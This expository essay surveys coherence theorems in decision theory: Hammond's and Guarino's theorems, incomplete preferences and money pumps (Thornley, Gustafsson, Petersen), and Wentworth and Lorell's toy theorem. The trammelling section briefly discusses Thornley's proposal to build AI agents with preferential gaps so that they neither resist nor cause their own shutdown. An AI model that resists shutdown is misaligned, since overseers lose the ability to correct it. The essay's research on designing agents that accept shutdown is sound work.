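The third axiom is the most demanding. Hammond notes that even a naive agent who ignores future changes in their own tastes satisfies the second axiom, although such an agent's actual choices usually differ from their plans. The third axiom rules out most such behaviour. It also resembles the reduction to a single choice, since under both, two games are equivalent if they make the same results available.

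Hammond's original trees excluded chance events with probability zero, because including them would make the agent indifferent between all lotteries. If λ and μ each have probability zero in their mixtures with ν, both mixtures are ν, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Independence would then make the agent indifferent between λ and μ. Hammond considers the exclusion excusable for a single decision maker, who has no good reason to keep such events in the tree. But it is a serious limitation in a game with several players, because checking whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium requires considering how the players would respond if someone deviated, and in equilibrium the probability of a deviation is zero.

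He solves this by replacing zero with an *infinitesimal*, a positive number ε that is smaller than every positive real number. Suppose states *a*, *b* and *c* have weights 1, 2ε and ε. For practical purposes the agent is certain of *a*. If an observation rules out *a*, the ε cancels, and the new probabilities are 2/3 for *b* and 1/3 for *c*.

Suppose the agent must then choose between a bet that pays 3 in *b* and a bet that pays 4 in *c*, each paying nothing otherwise. The first bet has an expected value of 2 and the second has 4/3. At the start, the plan to take the first bet is better by (6ε − 4ε)/(1 + 3ε) = 2ε/(1 + 3ε), where 1 + 3ε is the total weight. This difference is too small to outweigh any difference in ordinary expected utility, but it breaks the tie between the two plans.

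A further axiom requires infinitesimal probabilities to work in this way, so that they can break ties in the agent's ordinary choices but not overturn those choices. Hammond proves that an agent who satisfies all the axioms maximises a *lexicographic* expected utility. The agent compares options first by ordinary expected utility, then breaks ties by the terms in ε, then by those in ε², and so on, using the same utility function at every level. Conversely, any agent who chooses in this way satisfies all the axioms.

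*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) again considers trees in which any probability specified for a chance event is strictly positive.

These theorems assume that the agent behaves consistently across a vast range of decision trees, which is a much stronger condition than avoiding dominated strategies. They therefore do not show that an undominated strategy in a particular game maximises expected utility. The infinitesimal version also takes the probabilities as given, so it yields a utility function but no prior.

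### Guarino's theorem

Guarino deals with points of zero probability more directly. His complete class theorem covers finite games with perfect memory and ranked outcomes, with the other players' strategies as the hidden state.

The theorem is about *sequentially rational* strategies. A strategy is sequentially rational if a single utility function that respects the player's ranking, together with some system of beliefs, makes it optimal at every decision point that the strategy itself does not rule out. The system of beliefs gives probabilities for each decision point, including points that the player initially considered impossible. At each point, the player must be certain of having reached it. If the beliefs at an earlier point gave a later point positive probability, the beliefs at the later point must follow from them by Bayes' rule. If they gave it probability zero, the player can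 adopt new probabilities there.

The matching dominance condition applies Börgers's idea at each decision point. A strategy is *conditionally B-dominated* if, at some decision point it does not rule out, it is Börgers-dominated when we consider only the strategies and hidden states that lead to that point. This means that for every nonempty set of those states, at least one of those strategies dominates it on that set.

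Guarino proves that a strategy is sequentially rational exactly when it is not conditionally B-dominated. This condition differs from the one for one-turn games, as the plan to hand over a point on a 7 shows. The plan is not Börgers-dominated in the game as a whole, because it is optimal for someone who is certain not to hear a 7. But once the player hears a 7, passing is better in every remaining state, so the plan is conditionally B-dominated and no beliefs about the second roll could justify it.

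Guarino also proves that undominated strategies are never conditionally B-dominated. Suppose σ is conditionally B-dominated at some decision point. Then, when the set considered is all the hidden states that lead to that point, some strategy τ does at least as well as σ in every one of them and better in at least one. A player with perfect memory knows when they have reached the point, so they can switch to τ there and follow σ everywhere else. The combined strategy has the same outcome as σ in every state that does not lead to the point, so it dominates σ in the whole game.

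Together, these two results imply that every undominated strategy in a finite game of this kind is sequentially rational. This is stronger than the link, which requires a strategy to be optimal only at the start. A sequentially rational strategy can still be dominated, as the one-turn example of A = (4, 0) and E = (4, 1) shows.

Guarino presents his theorem from the point of view of an outside observer who knows how the player ranks the outcomes and sees which strategy they choose. If that strategy is undominated, the observer can always find utilities and beliefs that explain the choice. But the theorem applies to one game at a time, and the same player's choices in another game may require a different utility function. Hammond's axioms guarantee a single utility function for all decision trees, because they restrict how the agent's choices in different trees can relate to each other.

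## Options that cannot be ranked

Every proof so far that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising expected utility has assumed that the player ranks any two outcomes or counts them as tied. *Let's look for coherence theorems* assumes only a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. With such preferences, the implication fails even in a game with one turn, two hidden states and five options.

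Someone who prefers neither of two options to the other may be indifferent, which means they like each at least as much as the other. Or they may have a *preferential gap*, which means they like neither at least as much as the other. Either way, they will pick one if they have to, so a single choice doesn't show which attitude they have. Thornley separates the two with a sweetening test, which improves one option slightly. Someone who was indifferent will now prefer the improved option, but someone with a preferential gap may still have no preference. For example, someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer the first if it gains an eleventh. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

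In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, Gustafsson (2022) uses the same test but makes an option slightly worse instead of slightly better. He adds that if every small change produced a preference between the options, we could treat the original lack of preference as indifference.

A utility function gives every option a number, so it either ranks one of any two options higher or treats them as equal, which leaves no gaps. Thornley concludes that nobody can represent an agent with gaps as an expected-utility maximiser. But the link only requires a utility function that respects the preferences the player does have, and this function may rank the egg and the album in either order. Suppose there is only one hidden state and finitely many outcomes. If no available outcome is better than *x*, then some utility function that respects the player's preferences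 puts *x* at the top. Incomplete preferences therefore don't automatically break the link, and a counterexample needs at least two hidden states.

### A counterexample with one turn

Let *a* be the egg with one dollar, *a*⁺ the egg with two dollars and *a*⁻ the egg alone. Let *b*, *b*⁺ and *b*⁻ be the album with the same amounts. The player prefers more money to less when the item is the same, but cannot rank any version of the egg against any version of the album.

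| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | *a* | *b* |
| *t*₁ | *b* | *b* |
| *t*₂ | *a* | *a*⁺ |
| *t*₃ | *b*⁻ | *b*⁺ |
| *t*₄ | *a*⁺ | *a*⁻ |

To dominate *s*, an option would have to give an egg in state 1 and an album in state 2, since nothing else is at least as good as what *s* gives in those states. Each of the other four options gives the same item in both states, so none of them dominates *s*.

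No prior and utility function *u* exist for which *s* maximises expected utility. Suppose first that both states have positive probability. If *s* maximised expected utility, *u*(*a*) would be at least *u*(*b*), because *s* and *t*₁ differ only in state 1, and *u*(*b*) would be at least *u*(*a*⁺), because *s* and *t*₂ differ only in state 2. Then *u*(*a*) would be at least *u*(*a*⁺), but the player prefers *a*⁺ to *a*. If the player is certain of state 1, *t*₄ is better than *s*, because it adds a dollar to the egg. If the player is certain of state 2, *t*₃ is better than *s*, because it adds a dollar to the album.

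Valdes held that, in one-turn games, the complete class theorem shows that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising expected utility, but this does not follow for the partially ordered outcomes in his own model. The player who chooses *s* takes an egg in state 1, where an album was available, and an album in state 2, where a better egg was available. Either choice is reasonable for someone who cannot compare eggs with albums, but no single utility function makes both optimal.

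Two utility functions, one for each state, could make *s* maximise expected utility. Suppose the utilities in state 1 run from 0 to 5 in the order *b*⁻, *b*, *b*⁺, *a*⁻, *a*, *a*⁺, and those in state 2 have the eggs at the bottom and the albums at the top. If the states are equally likely, *s* averages 4, *t*₂ averages 3 and the others average 2.5. This method works for any undominated strategy if there are finitely many hidden states and outcomes. Each state gets a complete ranking that places the strategy's outcome below only those outcomes that the player actually prefers to it. The strategy stays undominated under these rankings, so the construction for one-turn games gives the utilities and the prior.

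This fits a result about incomplete preferences. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. The remaining axioms let a convex set of expected utilities represent the agent, but the value of an outcome can then depend on the state. At least one member of the set is an ordinary pair of a prior and a utility function, but Nau had to strengthen another axiom to make every member such a pair. Utilities that vary with the state are a poor remedy for Valdes's conjecture. An outcome is supposed to include everything the player cares about, so an egg should not be worth more than an album in one state and less in the other.

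### When the player knows the odds

The counterexample might depend on the fact that dominance ignores probabilities. Suppose a fair coin has decided which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin fell, the player cannot rank the contents of the two boxes, so taking the right box is undominated. But each box is equally likely to contain the egg or the album, and the left box also contains a dollar, so at these odds the left box has higher expected utility under every utility function that respects the player's preferences.

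Philosophers call this *opaque sweetening*, and they disagree about whether choosing the right-hand box is a mistake. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it is. They defend the principle of stochastic dominance, by which an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of better outcomes. Under the rival view, statewise maximality, the agent compares the gambles state by state and may choose either box. Francis and Gustafsson assume that preferences are transitive, that Savage's sure-thing principle holds, and that reasoning from chances is appropriate at least where every outcome is comparable.

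A player with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated options and still choose the right box, even though it doesn't maximise expected utility under any utility function at the known odds. This is not a counterexample to the link, because the link allows any prior. A player who was 90% sure that the right box held the album, and who valued albums far above eggs, would choose it.

Adopting stochastic dominance would rule out the right box, but it does not by itself rule out *s*. If both states are possible, *s* gives some chance of an egg and some chance of an album, while each of its four rivals gives only eggs or only albums, so none of them can match *s* on both. But if state 1 has a known probability *p*, the player can randomise, choosing *t*₁ with probability 1 − *p* and *t*₂ otherwise. The chance of *b* is then 1 − *p*, as with *s*, and the remaining probability *p* is split between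 *a* and *a*⁺ instead of going entirely to *a*. So a player who knows the odds, can randomise and accepts stochastic dominance has a reason to reject *s*. In Valdes's model the player has no known odds and does not randomise, so the counterexample still holds.

### The two-step trade

A player with gaps in their preferences can therefore avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility. The coherence argument might still work if gaps tended to lead agents into dominated strategies, because agents would then have to lose their gaps to avoid such strategies. The usual argument that gaps have this effect is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for free.

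In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest money pump for incomplete preferences. The agent owns the egg and a dollar, and knows in advance which two trades it will be offered.

1. The agent can keep the egg and the dollar, which ends the game, or swap both for the album.
2. After swapping, the agent can keep the album or swap it for the egg alone.

The agent does not prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so they may accept the first trade. They don't prefer the album to the egg alone, so they may accept the second. They end up with the egg but not the dollar, which is worse than what they started with. The game involves no uncertainty, and the plan to accept both trades is dominated.

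The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't require it, since refusing either trade would have been just as consistent with them. Gustafsson calls such a pump *non-forcing* and considers it an implausible way to exploit someone, because the trader may end up having exchanged an album for an egg and a dollar.

Agents can also lose by trading too little. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, discuss an agent that will not swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth had written four years earlier that such an agent need not follow a dominated strategy, but by 2023 he thought that incomplete preferences do imply one. Suppose the agent has an anchovy pizza and could swap it for a mushroom pizza, then swap that for an anchovy pizza and a dollar. If it accepts only swaps to things it prefers, and does not plan ahead, it will refuse the first swap and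 miss the dollar. An agent that considered both trades together would reject only the option of keeping the original pizza, because it could have an anchovy pizza and a dollar instead.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley's answer to the two-step trade is a policy of never choosing anything the agent likes less than an option they have already refused. An agent who follows it may give up the egg and the dollar for the album, but will then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. Since they do not prefer the egg to the album, refusing does not leave them with something they like less.

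A policy that sometimes required the agent to choose the worse of two options would be less attractive. Thornley proves that this one never does, under three assumptions:

- the agent's strict preferences are transitive;
- the agent knows in advance which trades are coming;
- the agent can use backward induction, that is, predict their own later choices and take them into account earlier.

Suppose the agent can either take X or move on to a choice between Y and Z. An agent with foresight would take X if both Y and Z were worse than X. So if the agent has moved on, at least one of the two is not worse than X, and the policy allows at least one option. If the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, the agent must take Z. This would go against their preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have taken X instead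 of moving on.

The argument extends to larger trees. Suppose several options remain and at least one is allowed. Let M be an allowed option such that the agent prefers no other allowed option to it. The agent can't prefer a forbidden option to M either. Any forbidden option is worse than something the agent turned down, so if the agent preferred it to M, M would also be worse than the thing turned down, and the policy would forbid M too.

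The policy depends on the agent's preferences being transitive. Without transitivity, an agent could prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have a gap between X and Z. Once they had passed up X, the policy would forbid Y and leave only Z, although they prefer Y to Z. The agent also needs foresight, because if they give up X for what looks like an equally good option, they may find that only worse things are left. Thornley thinks such a loss reflects ignorance of the trades or poor reasoning, and not necessarily a defect in the agent's preferences.

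In most games the player also faces a hidden state and does not know what outcome an action will bring. The same idea works if the player applies it to whole strategies. A finite game always has an undominated strategy, even when some outcomes are unranked, so the player can choose one at the start and follow it. The player will never have to pass up a continuation that dominates the rest of the plan, because a strategy that switched to that continuation would dominate the original one, as in Guarino's proof.

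### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formally treats finite decision trees that may include chance events. The agent has one set of probabilities but a set of utility functions rather than a single one. It likes one plan at least as much as another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high.

Petersen requires only that preferences be *Suzumura consistent*, a condition weaker than transitivity that comes from the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences meet it if no chain of "at least as good as" judgements that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argued that rationality demands no more than this, and proposed a rule for choosing called *Strong Maximality*. The agent discards every option that is worse than another,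 then any option they consider exactly as good as a discarded one. Bradley proved that this rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

Petersen's own rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, adds a condition based on earlier choices. Among the plans that Strong Maximality now allows, the agent rejects any that was worse, at an earlier point, than another plan the rule allowed then. In the two-step trade, the plan that ends with the egg alone was worse at the start than keeping the egg and the dollar, so the agent rejects it. The added condition only decides between options that are tied or cannot be ranked, so it never requires the agent to choose something over an option they prefer.

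The theorems say that agents who follow this rule are *invulnerable*. Their preferences never force them into a sure loss, and they never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain when their preferences merely permit it. How much Petersen has to assume depends on how the agent plans:

- An agent who makes a fresh plan at every turn, without asking whether they will stick to it, is invulnerable if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
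- An agent who works backwards from predictions of their own later choices is invulnerable without that assumption. Strong Maximality alone is not enough for this agent, so the added condition is essential.
- An agent who settles on a plan and carries it out regardless is invulnerable almost by definition.

An agent can be invulnerable without maximising expected utility. Suppose Petersen's agent faces the one-turn game with the egg and the album, assigns both states positive probability, cannot randomise, and has a set containing every utility function that respects its preferences. Each rival to *s* is worse than *s* under some function in the set, so the agent prefers none of them and may choose *s*. But under every function in the set, some rival beats *s*, though not always the same one, so *s* does not maximise expected utility under any of them.

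### Do the gaps disappear over time?

If an agent must remember what they have refused and choose accordingly, their later behaviour may start to look like that of someone with complete preferences. Petersen calls this worry *trammelling*. It matters in practice for Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to design AI agents that neither resist nor try to cause their own shutdown, because gaps that vanished after a few decisions would be no use for this.

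Petersen replies, in a section written with Eric Chen, that we should distinguish what an agent is permitted to choose from what it actually chooses. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water stands five metres from each. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but this does not show that it preferred hay all along or would choose hay again tomorrow.

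Wentworth objected in the comments that the agent seems to select a plan at the start and then act as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, the trammelling still happens, but all at once, and what the agent does matters for shutdown, not what it was permitted to do. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, since an agent that picks the album might pick the egg if it faced the same options again.

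Another reader asked for a decision tree in which complete preferences could not represent such an agent, and Petersen gave an example with two successive choices. The agent first takes *a* or *b*⁺, then takes *a*⁺ or *b*, and keeps both items. Taking *a* and then *b* is a mistake, because *b*⁺ and *a*⁺ together would have been better. The other three combinations are acceptable.

An agent with complete preferences that adds up the utilities of the items could not find the same three combinations equally good. If *a* with *a*⁺ is as good as *b*⁺ with *a*⁺, then *a* is worth as much as *b*⁺. If *b*⁺ with *a*⁺ is as good as *b*⁺ with *b*, then *a*⁺ is worth as much as *b*. Since *b*⁺ is worth more than *b*, *a* would be worth more than *a*⁺, when it should be worth less. Anyone who modelled the agent with incomplete preferences as having complete ones would therefore wrongly rule out some of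 what it might do.

When nothing is hidden, any undominated plan is optimal for some utility function, so an observer who sees only the agent's plan can always explain it by complete preferences. This supports Wentworth. When there are hidden states, such an explanation is not always possible, which supports Petersen. For example, an agent that commits to *s* follows a plan that no complete preferences would select, whatever prior the observer tries.

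### When future options are unknown

The agents in these arguments know the tree, or at least have probabilities for what may come. Wentworth suspected that the counterexamples depend on small trees, where most possible trades in effect have zero probability, and that they would matter less if there were many more opportunities to trade. Petersen pointed out that the theorems hold for trees of any finite size. An agent who has not considered some future options is a harder case.

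Suppose the agent swaps the egg and the dollar for the album and expects no more offers. Someone then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. An agent who had owned the album from the start could accept or refuse, but this one has already turned down the egg with a dollar, so Thornley's policy requires them to refuse. Their earlier trade has settled a choice between two things they cannot compare, which is trammelling in Petersen's sense.

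Petersen shows that the effect has limits. It does not occur if the unexpected turns add no new outcomes to the tree. If they do add new outcomes, the effect is still limited when outcomes fall into separate classes, such as eggs and albums, with everything comparable inside a class and nothing comparable across classes. The agent then always remains free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. Here the best egg and the best album would always remain open. These results assume transitive preferences and no chance events, and Petersen left the combination of chance and unforeseen options for later work.

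Unforeseen options can still hurt the agent. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, they might lose the album and have to choose between two damaged eggs. Both are worse than something they refused, so the policy permits neither. But someone with complete preferences who was indifferent between the original options could have made the same exchange and suffered the same loss.

A reader of Valdes's post raised a related worry about stubbornness. A woman turns down her first suitor, finds all the later ones worse, refuses each of them because of the policy, and ends up alone. Whether the policy recommends this depends on how she ranks being alone. If she cannot rank it against marrying any of the suitors, then, as the reader recognised, she has done nothing wrong by her own standards. If being alone is worse for her than marrying a later suitor, then by transitivity it is also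 worse than marrying the first. The policy therefore forbids being alone too, and gives her no reason to choose it over marrying a later suitor.

### Gustafsson's case against looking back

Gustafsson rejects the basis of policies like Thornley's. Once the agent owns the album, the egg with the dollar is no longer available. The earlier chance to keep it is a sunk cost, and in his view only the options that remain should guide the second choice, a principle he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*. If this principle holds, swapping the album for the egg alone cannot be irrational, because the agent does not prefer the album.

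But accepting both trades is irrational as a whole, so Gustafsson concludes that the mistake must lie in accepting the first, when the agent turned down what they later regret losing. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do afterwards, so accepting the first trade is irrational even for an agent who would go on to keep the album. Agents with gaps should therefore not exchange a sure thing for a later choice that offers nothing they prefer to it and might leave them with a worse version of it.

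A cautious agent keeps the egg and the dollar, so the two-step trade fails as a money pump. Gustafsson then builds a longer pump that exploits this caution. The agent begins with the egg and two dollars, and adding two dollars to either the egg or the album would not make the agent prefer it to the other. The agent receives up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the game.

| Offer | Result of accepting |
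|---|---|
| 1 | Egg and one dollar |
| 2 | Egg alone |
| 3 | Album and one dollar |
| 4 | Album alone |

Refusing all four offers leaves the agent with the egg and two dollars. Reasoning backwards, they see that they might accept the fourth offer, since they cannot rank the album against the egg and two dollars. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave them with the album alone, which is worse than the album and a dollar, and could not lead to anything they prefer to the album and a dollar. So, if they are cautious, they accept the third. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and they might choose either. Refusing the first offer could then leave them with the egg alone, which is worse than the egg and a dollar, and could not lead to anything they prefer to the egg and a dollar. So they accept the first offer and lose a dollar that they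 could have kept by refusing everything, which makes this pump forcing, unlike the two-step trade.

An agent who follows Thornley's policy avoids this outcome. If they reach the fourth offer, they have already refused the album with a dollar, so they will not accept the album alone. They can foresee this at the third offer, so they know that refusing it leads to the egg and two dollars. They will not accept the second offer either, because it is worse than the first. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the egg with two dollars or the album with one, and neither is worse than the egg with one dollar.

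So the disagreement is about whether refused options may count in later choices. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if a rule for settling gaps could rationally bind an agent, because this would contradict Decision-Tree Separability. He defends that principle separately in a chapter against resolute choice, and *Money-Pump Arguments* lists it as one of ten premises of the case for completeness. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, similarly questions why, in his argument against cyclic preferences, an agent who can see the whole tree should choose as though each decision were the last.

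The sunk-cost objection has some force against a person who keeps refusing good offers out of loyalty to an old decision. It has less force here, because the agent uses the option it refused only to choose between things it cannot otherwise rank. Gustafsson is also arguing about what rationality requires, while the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable agents will do. An agent that can remember its choices or carry out a plan can easily avoid these losses, even if a philosopher would call its reasons for doing so defective.

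Valdes's players have perfect memory, so their strategies can include a rule about options they have refused, and dominance gives no reason to exclude it. Complete preferences do make choosing simpler. An expected-utility maximiser can choose the best continuation from the options that remain and forget the rest, whereas a player with gaps in their preferences needs a plan or a record of what they have turned down. In some endless games, committing to a plan can also matter for players with complete preferences.

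## Planning for a final state at a known date

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) asked which patterns of choice an expected-utility maximiser could never produce when nothing is hidden and the game ends on a known date.

In this setting, a *state* is the current situation in the game, which the player can see in full. On each turn, the player's action determines the next state with certainty. The game ends at a fixed time *T*, and only the state at time *T* has any value. A *policy* gives an action for every state at every time. Unlike a strategy, it cannot depend on earlier events unless the current state records them, and it also covers states that the player would never reach by following it.

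If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal in this trivial case and no other.

### Working backwards from the last turn

Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, explains the method behind the proof with a number game. The player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Each turn offers four moves:

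- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

A move that would take the number outside the range has no effect. Only the final number counts.

The *value* of a number at a given time is the best final result the player can reach from it. Suppose each final number is worth its own size, and the player has 23 with two turns left. The next number can be 23, 25, 22 or 70. With one turn left, the best results from these are 70, 76, 24 and 72, respectively. So the value of 23 with two turns left is 76, and the player should add 2, even though another move gives 70 immediately.

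Working backwards from the last turn and repeating this step for every number takes 100 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 evaluations. Trying every sequence of moves would take more than a million evaluations for each starting number.

The value of a number is always the highest value among the numbers the player can move to next. Changing the worths of the final numbers can change the values but not this rule, which is called a *Bellman equation*. If a table of values breaks the rule anywhere, no worths for the final numbers could have produced that table.

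### From choices to equal values

A policy's choices restrict what the values of states could be, even though the policy doesn't specify those values. Suppose the policy moves to state A when it could have moved to B. If the policy is optimal, A must be at least as valuable as B at that time. The value of each state is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from it, so the final state reached from A must be worth at least as much as the one reached from B.

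Now suppose that, at the same time but from a different state, the policy moves to B when it could have moved to A. The two final states must then be equally valuable. Wentworth and Lorell call this kind of reversal an inconsistent *revealed preference*, where a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices. If X must have the same value as Y, and Y the same value as Z, then X must have the same value as Z. If such chains connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when all of them have the same value.

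The simplest example is a policy of always staying put in a game where every state is reachable from every other. In each state, the player could go anywhere but chooses to remain, so every state must be among the best, which means they are all equally good.

For the converse, suppose the chains do not connect all the final states. We can group together the states that must have equal values. The remaining inequalities between groups cannot form a loop, because groups in a loop would have to be equal and so would already be one group. We can therefore list the groups in an order that respects every inequality, and give the lowest group a value of 1, the next a value of 2, and so on. With these values, no single departure from the policy leads to a better final state. Working back from the last turn, we can show that no series of departures does either, so the policy is optimal for these values.

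A loop can arise even if the player never reverses a choice. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* uses the example of someone who swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie, and could have kept what they had each time. Each choice is between a different pair of options. If this is the last turn, the carrot must be worth at least as much as the cookie, the pizza at least as much as the carrot, and the cookie at least as much as the pizza, so all three must be worth the same. The theorem is true only if such loops count as inconsistencies, and Wentworth and Lorell treat them that way in the second half of their proof.

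This is the cycle behind the money pump, but nobody has to charge the player for the swaps. Wentworth and Lorell consider this an advantage, since critics often object that in real life no one is waiting to exploit inconsistent agents.

The argument allows a player who is indifferent between two options to pick either. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* also considers a stricter standard, under which an indifferent player must choose at random, so any definite choice reveals a strict preference. No values then fit the cycle of cookie, carrot and pizza. But the stricter standard rules out sensible behaviour. Suppose a player wants to end up with a pizza, can swap any item for any other, and has two turns left. Getting the pizza now and getting it on the last turn are equally good, so a player who simply takes it now and keeps it would fail the standard.

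### How much the theorem rules out

Few policies fail the more lenient standard. If there is some final state that a policy never enters from any state on the last turn, the policy always gets the highest possible value when that state is worth 0 and every other state is worth 1. It is therefore optimal for values that are not all equal, and it passes. A policy can fail only if, for every final state, there is some state from which its last move leads there. If the game has the same states at every time, this requires the last move to send different states to different states. With ten states that are all reachable from one another, only about one in 2,756 possible last moves does this, so a policy whose actions were chosen at random in advance would almost certainly pass.

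*Coherence* could instead be a matter of degree. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024) compares two groups of policies. The first group contains policies that are optimal for randomly drawn reward functions, with simpler functions more likely to be drawn. The second contains policies drawn uniformly at random. A policy is more coherent if it is more typical of the first group.

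Wentworth and Lorell extend their result to approximately optimal policies. If each choice may fall short of the best by up to ε, opposite choices between A and B show that their values differ by at most ε, not that they are equal. These differences can add up, so we can infer little from a long chain about the states at its ends.

The result also depends on the player earning nothing before time *T*. If a player can earn rewards on the way, any policy is optimal for some rewards, such as one point for every action that the policy prescribes. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and conclude that coherence is a substantial requirement only for players who plan for something far in the future. When a reader asked about a game that also rewarded the state at one intermediate time, Wentworth replied that the theorem could cover a few such rewards, but that there must be long stretches without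 any.

There must also be different routes to the same state. In the comments, Steven Byrnes pointed out that the theorem is trivial if the player always starts in the same place and can reach each state by only one path. Each final state then identifies every action that led to it. We can therefore make any policy optimal by valuing each final state at minus the number of times the path to it departs from the policy. A player who follows the policy from any point onwards adds no further departures, so they cannot do better.

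Adding a record of the past to each state has the same effect. Another reader imagined someone who goes to prize room A after entering a building by the front door, but to prize room B after entering by the side door. If both routes pass through the same hall, the person chooses inconsistently there. If the state includes which door the person used, the inconsistency disappears, because "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* applied the point to language models. If the state is all the text so far and each action adds a piece of text, only one path leads to each state, so every language model counts as coherent.

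Byrnes thinks that many routes in the real world do lead to the same result, as far as anyone can measure. In principle, a preference for never telling a lie could be restated as an extremely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules decades later, but he regards this as an irrelevant technicality. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the theorem's content depend on how finely we distinguish final states.

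Uncertainty about the current state is a more serious limitation. Wentworth and Lorell say it "completely destroys the proof". Suppose a coin lies under a cup and the player wins a prize for naming the side that faces up. In each state, one of the two calls wins, so the backward calculation gives both states the full value of the prize. But a player who cannot see the coin has to make the same call in both states, and will lose in one of them. The value of a position therefore depends on what the player knows, and a full theorem would have to derive the player's probabilities as well as their values. Moves with random results are easier to handle if the odds are known and the player can see the result of each move.

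### Why failing the test is not the same as being dominated

To compare the theorem with the link, we can treat the starting state and time as the hidden state, which the player observes immediately. A policy is then a strategy. If the player ranks all the final states and does not consider them all equally good, any policy that fails Wentworth and Lorell's test is dominated, because the backward calculation gives another policy that does at least as well from every starting point and better from at least one.

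This theorem requires a policy to be optimal in every state at every time, while the link requires a strategy to be optimal only at the start, under some prior. Suppose there are three states, all reachable from one another, and two turns. A policy moves to state 1 from any state on the first turn, then stays where it is on the second. If state 1 is the best and the game always begins on the first turn, this policy gets the best possible result. But it still fails the test, because it would stay in state 2 or 3 if it were ever there on the last turn.

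If the player has preferential gaps, a policy can fail the test without being dominated. Suppose one turn remains, and the player prefers an egg with a dollar to the egg alone but cannot rank a wedding album against either. If they hold the egg, they can swap it for the album. If they hold the album, they can swap it for the egg with the dollar, and if they hold the egg with the dollar, they can swap it for the egg alone. Suppose the player's policy is to keep whatever they have. They never refuse anything they prefer to it, so no other policy dominates this one. But for the policy to be optimal, the egg would have to be worth at least as much as the album, the album at least as much as the egg with the dollar, and that at least as much as the egg alone. All three would then have equal value, although the player prefers having the dollar.

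The policy in this example still maximises expected utility under a prior that makes the player certain of starting with the egg and the dollar. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has no prior, so it offers no way to discount the other two starting points. It therefore does not support the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, which Thornley denied in *There are no coherence theorems*. Wentworth and Lorell respond to talk of other kinds of preference by pointing out that agents with those preferences still have revealed preferences. That is true, but here the revealed preferences show a tie between two things when the player prefers one to the other.

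In the comments, the LessWrong user keith_wynroe objected that the theorem assumes most of what it should prove, because a coherence theorem should start from preferences and prove that a utility function exists. Wentworth replied that he starts from the idea of optimising something far away and asks what this implies about the policy that does the optimising. The objection is only partly fair, because the second half of the proof does construct values from choices. But this construction allows only values that rank or tie every pair of final states, so an observer who uses it can never discover a preferential gap.

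### Without a final date

The backward calculation begins with the final states, so it cannot begin if there is no *T*. We can still write the Bellman equation, but satisfying it no longer guarantees a good result.

Suppose a player can finish a task, which is worth 1, or wait and have the same choice on the next turn. Never finishing is worth 0. With a deadline, waiting is harmless until the last turn, when the player has to finish, so a policy of always waiting is not optimal. Without a deadline, the value of an unfinished task is still 1, because the player can finish it at any time. Waiting preserves this value, so on every turn it looks as good as finishing. A player who always waits never chooses an option with a lower value, but ends up with 0. (If finishing also became more valuable every turn, no time to finish would be best.)

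In the procrastination paradox, this happens to a series of agents. Each has one chance to press a button, and gets a reward if it or any later agent presses it. Each agent trusts a successor to press the button, so none of them presses it. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a related theorem about infinite series of logical theories in which each theory proves that the next one is sound.

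The Bellman equation can also have wrong solutions when there is no deadline. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, give an example in which one action leads to a state worth 1 and another leads to a state where the player stays forever and earns nothing. For the second state, the equation requires only that its value equal itself, so any number is a solution. If we choose 2, the worthless state looks better than the state worth 1. With a final date, the backward calculation would start by giving the worthless state a value of 0. Xuan and colleagues show that setting the value of all such states to 0 makes the solution unique, as does discounting later rewards.

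*Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) discusses similar problems in finding the shortest route to a destination. It distinguishes *proper* policies, guaranteed to arrive from every starting point, from *improper* ones, which are not. The standard calculations work well for proper policies but can go wrong because of improper ones.

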